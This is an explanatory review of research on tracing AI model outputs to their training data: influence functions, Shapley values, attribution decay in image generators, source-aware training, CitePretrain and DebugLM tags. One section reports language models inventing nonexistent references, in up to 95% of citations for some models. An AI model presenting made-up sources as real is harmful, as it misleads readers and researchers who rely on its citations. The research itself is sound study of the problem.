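Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested attribution methods on more practical tasks in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark that covers factual tracing, choosing training data and finding harmful examples, and found that no method did best on every task.

For the last task, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned a model on the mixture, and measured how well each method found the unsafe examples. They then repeated the test with some harmless conversations that contained a harmful request followed by a refusal, as happens in real safety training. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.01 or less for a random one.

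| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing internal representations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS (a gradient method for choosing data) | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| WildGuard (a harmful-text classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as unsafe, presumably because they resemble unsafe conversations in topic and style. The refusals had almost no effect on WildGuard, a safety classifier. A developer who only wants to remove harmful text would do better with a classifier, which doesn't need the trained model. Attribution might still be useful for a behaviour that nobody has built a classifier for, but the same kind of error could lead a developer to delete the examples from which the model learned to behave well.

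In the factual task, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting documents with incorrect ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that keyword search couldn't rely on shared words. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing normalised gradients placed 63% of the supporting documents in the top 50, while BM25 placed 31% there. Comparing the model's internal representations also found 63% and took much less computation. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name. As in Akyürek and colleagues' tests, which method did better depended largely on whether the query and the source shared rare words.

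### Agreement between training runs

Two training runs on the same documents produce different models, because developers usually start from random parameters and shuffle the data. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn all gave inconsistent scores when the data order changed. It compared lists of top examples by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of examples on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten with five examples in common have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33.

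Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how the range of possible models would change when the training data changes, not the result of a single run. On this view, earlier studies may have underestimated influence functions, because a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining might only mean that the effect of one example is too small to measure.

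A calculation shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose that deleting a document raises the loss on a query by 0.001 on average, while chance makes the loss vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. If we train *R* models with the document and *R* without it, the difference between their average losses has a standard error of

$$0.05\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}}$$

*R* must be 20,000 for the effect to be twice the standard error. Removing half the dataset has a much larger effect, so the LDS needs far fewer models.

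Mlodozeniec and colleagues also give influence functions a better theoretical basis. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum. They prove, under weaker conditions, that following an example's effect through a long enough training run gives the same answer as the influence function at the minimum the run reaches, except in directions where the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training. This supports using influence functions for models trained almost to a minimum, but large language models usually aren't trained that far.

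Averages can also hide a data point's effect. In one example, deleting a data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The ordinary linear datamodeling score (LDS) would miss this because it compares only averages. Something similar could happen with a rare behaviour that appears in only some training runs.

Attribution scores for individual passages can differ almost completely between training runs. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Yet within each run, the scores predicted the results of retraining well. If a model can learn the same thing from two passages, the one it sees first may have most of the effect, and shuffling the data could change which one that is.

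An auditor asking which documents shaped a particular model needs scores for that model's training run, even if no other run would give the same ranking. But a developer deciding what to leave out of the next model needs effects that recur across runs, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the method found no such effects for single passages.

Results were more consistent for whole categories of data. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages, at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data, and different runs showed similar patterns. This showed that the model was sensitive to those formats, but not whether they helped on balance. To test that, Lee and colleagues removed one format at a time from a further stretch of training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with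 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. Removing program code or verbal descriptions made little difference. However, worked examples had an advantage because the test problems used the same format.

### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve scoring methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from another model, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven language models with between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, then had every method rank the same 1,000 documents from each dataset. The rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on embeddings.

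Some disagreement between attribution methods is expected. Keyword search looks for textual support, while an influence function estimates causal influence, so they could rank documents differently and both be right. Disagreement between methods with the same aim is more worrying. Schoenegger and Roth found almost no overall correlation between simple gradient comparisons and an influence function that included the Hessian.

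One study suggests that attribution methods may agree about which of two documents matters more. It tested this by predicting one method's choice from the difference between another method's scores. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that used the same kind of information. But the test fitted a separate weight to the score difference for each query, and this weight could be negative, so two methods that ranked documents in exactly opposite orders would have predicted each other perfectly. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that one method can replace another.

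Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could exploit differences between attribution methods by choosing the one that supports the claim they want to make. For example, a company in a dispute over its training data could run several methods and publish only the results that ranked the disputed documents low. Agreeing on a method before anyone sees the scores would make this harder.

### From small models to deployed ones

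Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those people use. Retraining is the most direct test, but it takes more compute as models grow. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used 270 retrained models to check influence scores for a language model with 67 million parameters, and reports that the same check on a larger scale would have exceeded its compute budget. Kimi K2 has about 8,000 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in Quirke and colleagues' comparison, and repeating that comparison for Kimi K2's pretraining would require training it another 400 times. Tests on models with several billion parameters have mostly covered fine-tuning, and often check whether a method finds documents with the right label instead of measuring how the model behaves without them. Some methods cannot be run even at that size. For example, Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC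 on their 8-billion-parameter model.

Some evidence suggests that results from small models carry over to large ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on various datasets. Datasets that gave the small model a low loss on a given test tended to do the same for the large one, although training the small model took only 1/175 of the compute. The strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the small model. But this experiment compared whole datasets, not individual documents. Grosse and colleagues studied individual passages and found that the most influential ones shared words with the query in small models but shared its themes in larger ones. So even if an attribution method works well on a small model, we may not be able to infer how accurately it ranks passages for a large one.

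### What the scores are good enough for

The best-supported use of attribution is to produce a shortlist to investigate. If a third of the top ten sentences state a fact, a person can read all ten and pick those out. A developer who suspects that certain examples caused a behaviour can remove them as a group and retrain, at least for fine-tuning. This can work even if many individual scores are wrong, because the group only has to contain enough of the examples that matter. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most harmful, the retrained model became safer. Quirke and colleagues recommend methods like MAGIC when accuracy is crucial, such as for filtering hazardous knowledge, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest using them only on stretches of training short enough to check.

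Attribution can be used to choose training data, but the gains are small. In a test by Jiao and colleagues on a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing web pages by gradient similarity instead of at random raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 49.8% to 50.3%, but took 11 times as much computation. Using a classifier that rates pages' educational value raised accuracy to 50.6% with only 7% more computation than random choice. The position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out that the examples that most influenced a model in the past may not be the ones it should train on next. It argues that attribution is distinctively valuable for explaining why some data helps, and that researchers should judge methods by whether those explanations lead to better pretraining decisions.

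Current attribution scores are not accurate enough to establish that one document caused an output, or to divide payments among authors in proportion to their influence. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors could lead to unfair compensation or misplaced blame. A low score also doesn't prove that a document had no influence. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, a document from which the model learned the right answer ranked second to last.

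## Does every output have an identifiable source?

An attribution method can fail to identify a source for an output either because its scores are inaccurate or because no single document was the source. If we had enough compute to retrain a model without each document in turn, we would know every leave-one-out effect exactly, but for some outputs all of the effects might still be close to zero.

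### When either of two documents is enough

In the moon example, the encyclopedia entry and the worksheet each have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but the model loses the answer if both are removed. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The two zeros are correct, so a better estimate of the leave-one-out effect wouldn't change them, but they don't show that the answer came from neither document.

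The Shapley value avoids this mistake. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, and Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, applied it to training data. Imagine adding documents to an empty training set one at a time, retraining after each addition, and crediting each document with the improvement. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

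$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(\pi^i\cup\{i\})-v(\pi^i)\big]$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the score of a model trained on the documents in *S*, *n* is the number of documents, π is one order of the documents, and π*ⁱ* is the set of those before document *i* in that order. In the moon example, the score is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, and there are two orders. If the encyclopedia entry comes first, it gets a credit of 1 and the worksheet gets 0. If the worksheet comes first, the credits are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each document a Shapley value of ½.

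*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for assigning credit to documents, and only the Shapley value meets all of them. The credits must add up to everything the model gained from training. A document that never makes a difference must get no credit, and two documents that always make the same difference must get equal credit. If the performance score is a sum of separate scores, a document's credit must be the sum of its credits for each. Leave-one-out effects break the first condition, since in the moon example they add up to 0 instead of 1.

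If ten pages gave the diameter, each would have a Shapley value of 1/10. Each page's weight in a datamodel would be much smaller, about 1/512, because the page would affect the output only in random halves of the data that contained none of the other nine.

But an equal share of the credit doesn't show what would happen if we deleted a document. Suppose a model can say that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii only if it trains on two pages, one that gives his birthplace as Honolulu and one that places Honolulu in Hawaii. Each page again has a Shapley value of ½, but deleting either one would now remove the answer.

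| | Either document is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |

Shapley values also reward copying. Zheng and colleagues prove that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, the originals and the copies each get half the credit. A company that resold other people's data could therefore claim half the payment by including everything twice. Their alternative averages only over orders in which the originals come before the copies. If the worksheet's author took the figure from the encyclopedia, the encyclopedia entry would get all the credit. But this requires knowing who copied from whom, which nobody can learn from the trained model.

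Calculating exact Shapley values requires a model for every possible subset of the data. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) puts this at around 2*ⁿ* evaluations, or about a million for 20 documents. Ghorbani and Zou instead sample random orderings of the data, and stop working through each one when adding more data barely changes the score. This still means training many models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that assigns credit during a single run. Its most efficient form adds almost no running time. The paper applies it to the pretraining of large models, where the need to retrain many times had ruled out ordinary Shapley values.

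### A model with removable parts

In a real dataset, nobody knows in advance which items can substitute for one another. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Dai and Gifford measured the effect of this redundancy in image generators. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and repeatedly predicting what the picture would look like with less noise. Dai and Gifford asked how much a finished picture would change if one part of the training data had been left out.

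Using retraining to test whether an output depends on a particular part of the training data would take one new model for every part removed. A method called ablation avoids this by building each generator as an ensemble of smaller diffusion models, trained separately on different but overlapping portions of the data. At each step of generation, the program averages the components' predictions. To remove an image, it switches off every component trained on that image, then generates the picture again from the same noise. Because the remaining components were not trained on the image, the result doesn't rely on an approximation, as influence functions do.

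The components have to overlap so that removing one image doesn't remove others too. Four components can form six different pairs, so we could train a different pair on each of six images. If we switch off components 1 and 2 to remove one image, each of the other five is still in component 3 or 4. The number of combinations grows quickly with more components. Most ensembles in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, had 22 components, enough to give 705,432 images a different set of eleven.

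For each generated picture, the researchers removed each unit of training data in turn and recorded the largest change in the picture, which they call the counterfactual radius. A small radius means that the picture would have looked much the same whichever single unit was removed.

### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public datasets, including handwritten digits, celebrity photos and artworks. They generated 25 to 100 pictures with each ensemble and calculated the average radius. The radius tended to be smaller for ensembles trained on more images, a pattern they call attribution decay. The decline roughly followed a power law, in which doubling the training data always divides the radius by the same factor. The fit had an *R*² of 0.85 when they compared pixels and 0.59 when they used a neural network to compare the pictures'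 content (1 would be a perfect fit).

A unit was a single image in 16 of the ensembles, every photo of one person in six, and every work by one artist in two. The radius shrank with more data in all three groups. For example, a model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the picture considerably. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely the same.

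This also undermines the practice of tracing a picture to the training image it most resembles. If we remove that image and the new picture still resembles it more than any other, the image can't have been responsible for the match. Dai and Gifford used this test to calculate a false attribution rate, corrected for changes unrelated to the removed image. If the match remained 60% of the time when they removed the matching image and 80% of the time when they removed a random one, the rate would be 60/80, or 75%. The rate rose as the training sets grew.

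Exact independence was rare. To look for it, the researchers trained an ensemble on digits whose pixels were either fully black or fully white, so that two pictures could be identical. Each removal took out one of 190 random groups of about 316 images, according to the 2024 version. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of exactly zero, meaning that no removal changed them. For other pictures, "unattributable" means that every change was smaller than a threshold someone has to choose.

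Dai and Gifford tested several other explanations for the decay. One was that a single image is a smaller fraction of a larger dataset, so they divided the digits into 96 random groups and removed one group at a time. Each removal took out about 1% of the data regardless of the dataset's size, but the radius still shrank as the dataset grew. It also shrank when they trained ensembles on every image the same number of times, and when text prompts guided image generation.

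Ablation may exaggerate how fast attribution decays. In the 2024 version, each component usually trained on about half of the data, so removing one training image switched off about half of the ensemble, which could alter a generated picture even if that image had no effect on it. Components trained on very little data probably disagree more, so part of the decline in the radius may reflect growing agreement between components. But the same problem strengthens the result for large datasets, because a picture that hardly changes when half of the ensemble is missing can't have depended much on the one image those missing components had in common.

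### How far the result extends

The ensembles have an unusual design, and averaging many components might hide the influence of a single image. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the test with 1,282 ordinary diffusion models. They trained one on 256 digits and another on 1,024, then retrained each once for every image in its dataset, leaving that image out. The radius was again smaller for the larger dataset. This confirms the direction of the effect in ordinary models, but only for tiny pictures and small datasets.

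The 2024 version compared the two approaches more directly. For each of 1,024 generated pictures, the researchers listed the eight training images that looked most like it and the eight whose removal changed it most. The lists shared an image 272 times with ablation and 283 times with retraining, compared with about 159 expected by chance. Ablation and retraining therefore gave similar results overall, though they might differ for a particular picture.

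Commercial image generators train on up to a billion images, thousands of times as many as the largest ensemble. Dai and Gifford built their own models because the training data of existing ones isn't public, according to Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*. They expect the outputs of commercial models to be even harder to attribute. The trend makes this plausible, but commercial models also have far more parameters, which might let them store more detail about individual images.

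Some outputs of large models are near-copies of training images. Dai and Gifford acknowledge this, and cite a rate of about one in a million for a model trained on roughly a billion images. An average radius gives little information about such rare cases. Dai and Gifford suggest that a company could guarantee a picture was unattributable by generating pictures until it found one with a small radius.

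But a small radius doesn't guarantee that a picture is original. If the training data contained a hundred copies of a painting, a model could reproduce it exactly and the radius might still be zero, because removing any one copy would leave 99. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources* makes a similar objection, that a work survives in reproductions and descriptions after ablation removes its file. Dai accepts much of this in an interview for Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). He says a model trained without any of David Hockney's own paintings might still generate something like *A Bigger Splash* from parodies and other traces of it.

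The objection applies to more than copies, because removing one unit at a time can't detect when an output depends on several units jointly. The 2024 version lists this as a limitation. The test with 96 groups has the same problem, since removing a random group leaves many similar images behind. Removing all of an artist's work is a better test, but work by the artist's imitators and contemporaries remains. In Yavuz's article, Dai replies that if you removed every artwork, "obviously the model wouldn't exist." The 2026 paper likewise says that its results don't rule out attribution to larger groups. One could always attribute a picture to the entire training set, but Dai and Gifford leave open whether there is a useful grouping larger than a single artist and smaller than the whole set.

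They suspect that redundancy explains the decay, because the features a model needs occur in many places in its training data. If so, removing duplicates, which developers usually do to reduce memorisation, could also make outputs easier to attribute. This is unproven, but it fits the moon example, in which deleting the worksheet would make the encyclopedia entry indispensable.

### Facts and reasoning in language models

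Dai and Gifford tested only diffusion models. They think other kinds of models probably show the same decay, because redundancy is a property of the data. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), however, calls this an open question for large language models. The best evidence about text comes from influence functions.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to study two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they took 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence on each of the model's answers.

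The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. A lack of relevant sums in the sample doesn't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents that contained steps of the answer but had not ranked in the top 500.

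The influential documents for mathematics more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included code or equations for finding a slope. Documents that strongly influenced one slope question also tended to strongly influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap. Most control questions, which resembled the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, didn't have it either, so similar wording can't explain the whole pattern.

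Facts and reasoning differ more clearly in the kind of document that influences them than in the number of documents. Relative to the amount of information in the answer, individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning than on facts, which suggests that reasoning draws on more documents. But in the larger model, the top-ranked documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence on reasoning than on facts, which points the other way. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it.

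Ruis and colleagues ranked only a small sample of the pretraining data. The documents that mattered most for reasoning could have been so rare that the sample missed them, though Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. Their ranking method, EK-FAC, also predicted the effects of retraining only slightly better than chance in the GPT-2 comparison by Quirke and colleagues. Patterns across many documents are therefore more trustworthy than any one document's rank.

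### Which outputs have a source

A fact has a single source if only one document states it and the model couldn't infer it from the rest of the training data. A passage that a model recites usually comes from an identifiable work, but it may be impossible to identify the exact file, because the model could have learned the passage from any of several copies. When many pages repeat a fact, the source is the whole group, and the model's answer would change only if enough of those pages were removed together. A method, such as how to find a slope, also comes from a group of documents, but those documents may have little else in common, which makes the group much harder to define.

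Nobody yet knows what proportion of a language model's answers fall into each of these categories. Low attribution scores aren't enough to determine this, because a scoring method can miss redundant documents even when the gradients contain evidence of what the model learned from them, as Yu and colleagues found.

A version of Dai and Gifford's test for text would also have to specify what counts as a change. Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so a slightly lower probability often leads to the same word. With the random choices held fixed, many answers might stay identical whichever single document was deleted, even if some deletions made them measurably less likely. In other cases, one different token near the beginning could change the rest of the answer. Comparing meanings would avoid both problems, but researchers would still have to delete groups of related documents,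 as well as single ones, to distinguish an answer with many sources from one that depended on none of them.

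## Can a language model name its own sources?

All the attribution methods so far examine a model from outside and need its training data. Asking the model for its sources would be much easier, because nobody would have to index the corpus or store gradients, and a user could ask in the middle of a conversation. But ordinary training rarely rewards a model for linking a fact to the document it came from, and models often make up sources when people ask for them.

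### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that did not exist. Many of these combined real authors with made-up titles.

Newer models still do this. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of their references were invalid, depending on the model. Letting the models search online made no consistent difference.

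In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search. They took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it. They looked up the titles the models gave in four bibliographic indexes and found that 55% of the responses cited papers that did not exist. For the five models released in 2026, 35% of responses cited nonexistent papers, and only 32% were correct in every detail.

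The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.6, was fully correct 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 invented references in only 10% of its responses, but it declined to answer about half the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. The newest model in the test dates from May 2026, so the strongest current models may do better.

Even when a response named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, only 52% of the author lists were right. The models usually gave the correct first author and invented the others, perhaps because papers that cite a work often print only the first author's name.

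Even a correct reference would not show where a model learned something. Topaz and colleagues checked whether the papers the models cited were real, but not whether they supported the passages. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original published reference was itself made up, so there was no true source to name. The models rarely repeated these made-up references and usually produced new ones.

Invented references have spread widely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central contained about 12,700 of them in August 2025 alone.

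Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1 could cite from memory in *CitePretrain*. They showed it three examples, then asked it to answer questions and name the documents that supported its answers. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23% of its citations were correct. None were correct on questions based on scientific papers or web pages, although its answers to the scientific questions scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy.

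The zeros are partly due to the design of the test. A language model had written new titles for web pages that lacked usable ones, and GPT-4.1 could not have known those titles. For each scientific question, only one paper counted as correct. Wikipedia was easier because its titles are usually the names of people, places or things. In another test by Huang and colleagues, a Llama model with a billion parameters could often guess the right Wikipedia article without knowing the fact in question. It answered only 35% of trivia questions correctly, but 60% of its citations named the right article.

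### Did the answer come from the prompt or the weights?

Models are bad at naming documents, but their internal workings contain some information about where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, used a probe to try to tell whether a model had taken an answer from its prompt or its weights. A probe is a small classifier that makes a prediction from a model's hidden states (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text).

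To train the probe, the researchers needed answers whose origin they already knew. They took passages from Wikipedia, chose a name in each, and tested whether the model could supply the name without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to use its weights to complete a sentence about the passage. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read the name from the prompt.

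In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, linear probes distinguished the two cases with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.66, so the wording gave some clues, but not enough to explain the probes' higher score.

To check whether the probe was only detecting the presence of a useful passage in the prompt, Brink and colleagues asked about facts the model knew but added unrelated passages to the prompts. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from the weights. Its score fell to 0.72 when the unrelated passage contained the exact words of the answer. The researchers did not confirm that these passages were irrelevant, so some of the apparent errors may have been correct classifications.

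This could help explain a chatbot's mistakes. When a model needed its own knowledge but relied on a misleading passage instead, its error rate rose by up to 70%. But the probe treats all the training data as one source, "the weights", so it cannot tell one training document from another. It is also separate from the model and needs retraining for each new one.

### Source-aware training

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to cite individual training documents. They created 100,000 short documents about fictitious people. Each mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. One document stated that Lora Johnston worked at Microsoft Teams and that Isaiah Brown studied graphic design. Its identifier was "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters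 of each of the four surnames in it.

The researchers first continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, with the identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, with the correct answer and identifier as the target. They tested it on questions about the other half, which it had been pretrained on with identifiers but had not been trained to cite.

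How well the model could cite depended on where the identifiers went. When each document had its identifier only at the beginning or the end, the model could answer questions but cited poorly. A model trained with the identifier at the end learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question and its answer contain only one fact. Citing improved when the identifier followed every sentence, and the model named the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly.

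But the repeated identifiers made the training text about 80% longer, and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. One compromise left the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This did less damage but made the responses longer.

The model also had to be trained on several versions of each document with the sentences in different orders. Repeating the facts in other documents improved its answers but not its citations.

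The model could have guessed the identifiers from the surnames in them, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests an identifier containing "joh". Khalifa and colleagues therefore compared the model's top ten identifiers for questions about different people with the same surname. The lists overlapped little, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.08. This rules out the simplest kind of guessing, but the surname could still have narrowed the choice.

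A test that used random eight-digit numbers as document identifiers is more convincing, because the model could not infer the number from a fact about a person. It still named the right document 40% of the time. The software limited the model's answers to the 100,000 existing identifiers, but a random guess among them would almost never be right. The model must therefore have learned during training which identifier went with which fact.

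Each fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from. This is rarely true of real training data.

### How CitePretrain works

Huang and colleagues applied the same idea to more realistic text. Their corpus of about 390 million tokens combined Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and web pages with fictional documents, so that some of the facts would be new to the model.

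The researchers used titles as identifiers. In a preliminary test, a small model trained on scientific papers could identify a paper's title from its text 53% of the time, but succeeded only 2% of the time with numerical codes that grouped similar papers together. Titles are natural text and usually describe a paper's contents.

The full method has five steps:

1. **Passive indexing.** The title goes at the end of each chunk of a document, and the model trains on the result.
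2. **Forward examples.** A language model picks out important people, places and ideas in a document, then writes questions that name the title, such as "When was the White House built, according to *White House*?" Training on these questions and their answers teaches the model to go from a source to its facts.
3. **Backward examples.** A search program finds related passages from two to four documents. A language model then writes a question that requires several of them, and an answer with a title after each claim. This teaches the model to go from facts to their sources.
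4. **Instruction tuning.** The model trains on a few thousand ordinary questions whose answers include citations.
5. **Answering.** The model answers new questions without looking anything up. Whenever it starts a citation, the software only lets it write titles from the corpus. It therefore cannot invent a title, but it can choose the wrong one.

Steps 2 and 3 make up active indexing. The table shows citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. For long answers to the Wikipedia and web questions, a citation counted as correct if the cited document supported the claim. For the other two sets, the citation had to name the document the question came from.

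| Source of the questions | Instruction tuning only | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

Active indexing raised precision on the scientific questions from 2.4% to 32.6%, but two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. A larger model with 14 billion parameters did only slightly better, at 34.8%.

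Passive indexing probably failed for the same reason that putting identifiers at the end of documents failed for Khalifa and colleagues. When Huang and colleagues trained a model for longer on the same fictional documents, its accuracy at naming a document's title from the full text rose from 27% to 75%, but its accuracy when it had only a question and its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, accuracy was 95% from the full text and 54% from the question and answer.

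Backward examples helped more than forward ones. On the scientific questions, they gave a precision of 30.8% on their own, compared with 23.6% for forward examples. Backward examples put the fact before the source, as the model must when it cites. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that training text influences a model much less when it gives two linked pieces of information in the opposite order from the query.

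The main drawback of active indexing is the extra training text, which came to 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original corpus. Training the 7-billion-parameter model took 320 GPU-hours, compared with 43 for passive indexing. Doing the same for all of FineWeb would require generating roughly 100 trillion tokens. Precision on the fictional documents was still rising when the extra text reached 16 times the size of the original, so the best results might require even more text. A developer could generate less text by indexing only reliable sources, as Khalifa and colleagues suggest.

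### Could the model be guessing from titles?

Titles describe what documents are about, so a model might choose the most plausible title for its answer without having learned which document contained the fact. Huang and colleagues tested this with a model trained only on the fictional documents. They ranked all 6,822 titles by how similar in meaning they were to each question and answer, then checked whether the model did worse when the correct title ranked low.

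The correct title ranked 208th in similarity on average, so picking the most similar title would usually have failed. The model's precision was 56% when the correct title was among the most similar and 40% when it was among the least similar. The titles therefore helped, but the model had also learned links between facts and documents that weren't evident from the titles.

Sometimes the model cited the wrong document because its title sounded plausible. Asked how Boston was addressing unequal access to technology, the model cited *Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure*, but the question came from a document about Boston's infrastructure plans.

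In another case, the model correctly gave the date of the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which didn't contain the date. The date came from a fictional document about sports in the city.

### Dataset tags and DebugLM

Developers often need less detail than this. If a model has learned a harmful behavior, they may only want to know which dataset to fix or remove.

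In *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023) had already trained models to identify the provider of their data, such as the author of a book. They inserted a watermark of ten invisible characters into each provider's most distinctive sentences. Each character was one of six, which allowed about 60 million different watermarks. The models learned to include these watermarks in their own writing, where a program could read them.

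Wang and colleagues defined the source of a text as the provider whose data it correlated with most, so even a perfect watermark would show only that the text resembled that provider's data, not that the data caused the model to produce it. The model could regenerate a removed watermark from the text, which suggests that the text alone was often enough to identify the provider.

*DebugLM* adds a way for developers to switch source reporting on and off. Each dataset has its own tag, a special token that the researchers add to the model's vocabulary. A separate debug token at the start of a prompt turns reporting on. The model trains on two versions of every example. In the ordinary version, it sees a prompt *x* and learns to give the response *y*. In the other, the debug token *d* comes before the prompt and the dataset's tag *t* follows the response. The total loss is

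$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}(y\mid x)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(y,t\mid d,x)$$

where β sets how much weight the second version gets. Without the debug token, users see only the response.

The researchers used five datasets to train Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 8 billion parameters. They used four for instruction tuning: facts about invented authors (TOFU), medical questions (ChatDoctor), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and harmful requests (BeaverTails). They used the fifth, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge (WMDP), for a later stage of reinforcement learning. On questions held out from training, both models produced the correct tag about 96% of the time.

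A developer can also make the model refuse anything associated with a particular dataset by putting the debug token and the dataset's tag before the prompt. During training, the researchers added tags at random and taught the model to refuse when the tag matched the example's dataset and answer normally otherwise. In tests, the models refused almost every question from the chosen dataset and almost none from the others.

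This lets a developer respond to a problem quickly, without retraining. But it doesn't remove anything from the model, which will answer as before if the prompt lacks the tag.

The paper concludes that tagging preserves the model's general abilities, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 52.1% for the Llama model and from 70.1% to 68.7% for the Qwen model. The researchers did not run this test on models trained on the same data without tags, so the tags may not have caused the drops.

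### What a correct tag proves

DebugLM's tags could come from a memory of training, or the model could be inferring them from the content of the question and answer. The paper's comparison with outside tools, which had to identify the dataset from the response alone, suggests that such inference would be enough. The table shows how often each method was right, averaged over the five datasets.

| Method | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 |
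|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Longest sequence of shared words | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Embedding search | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |

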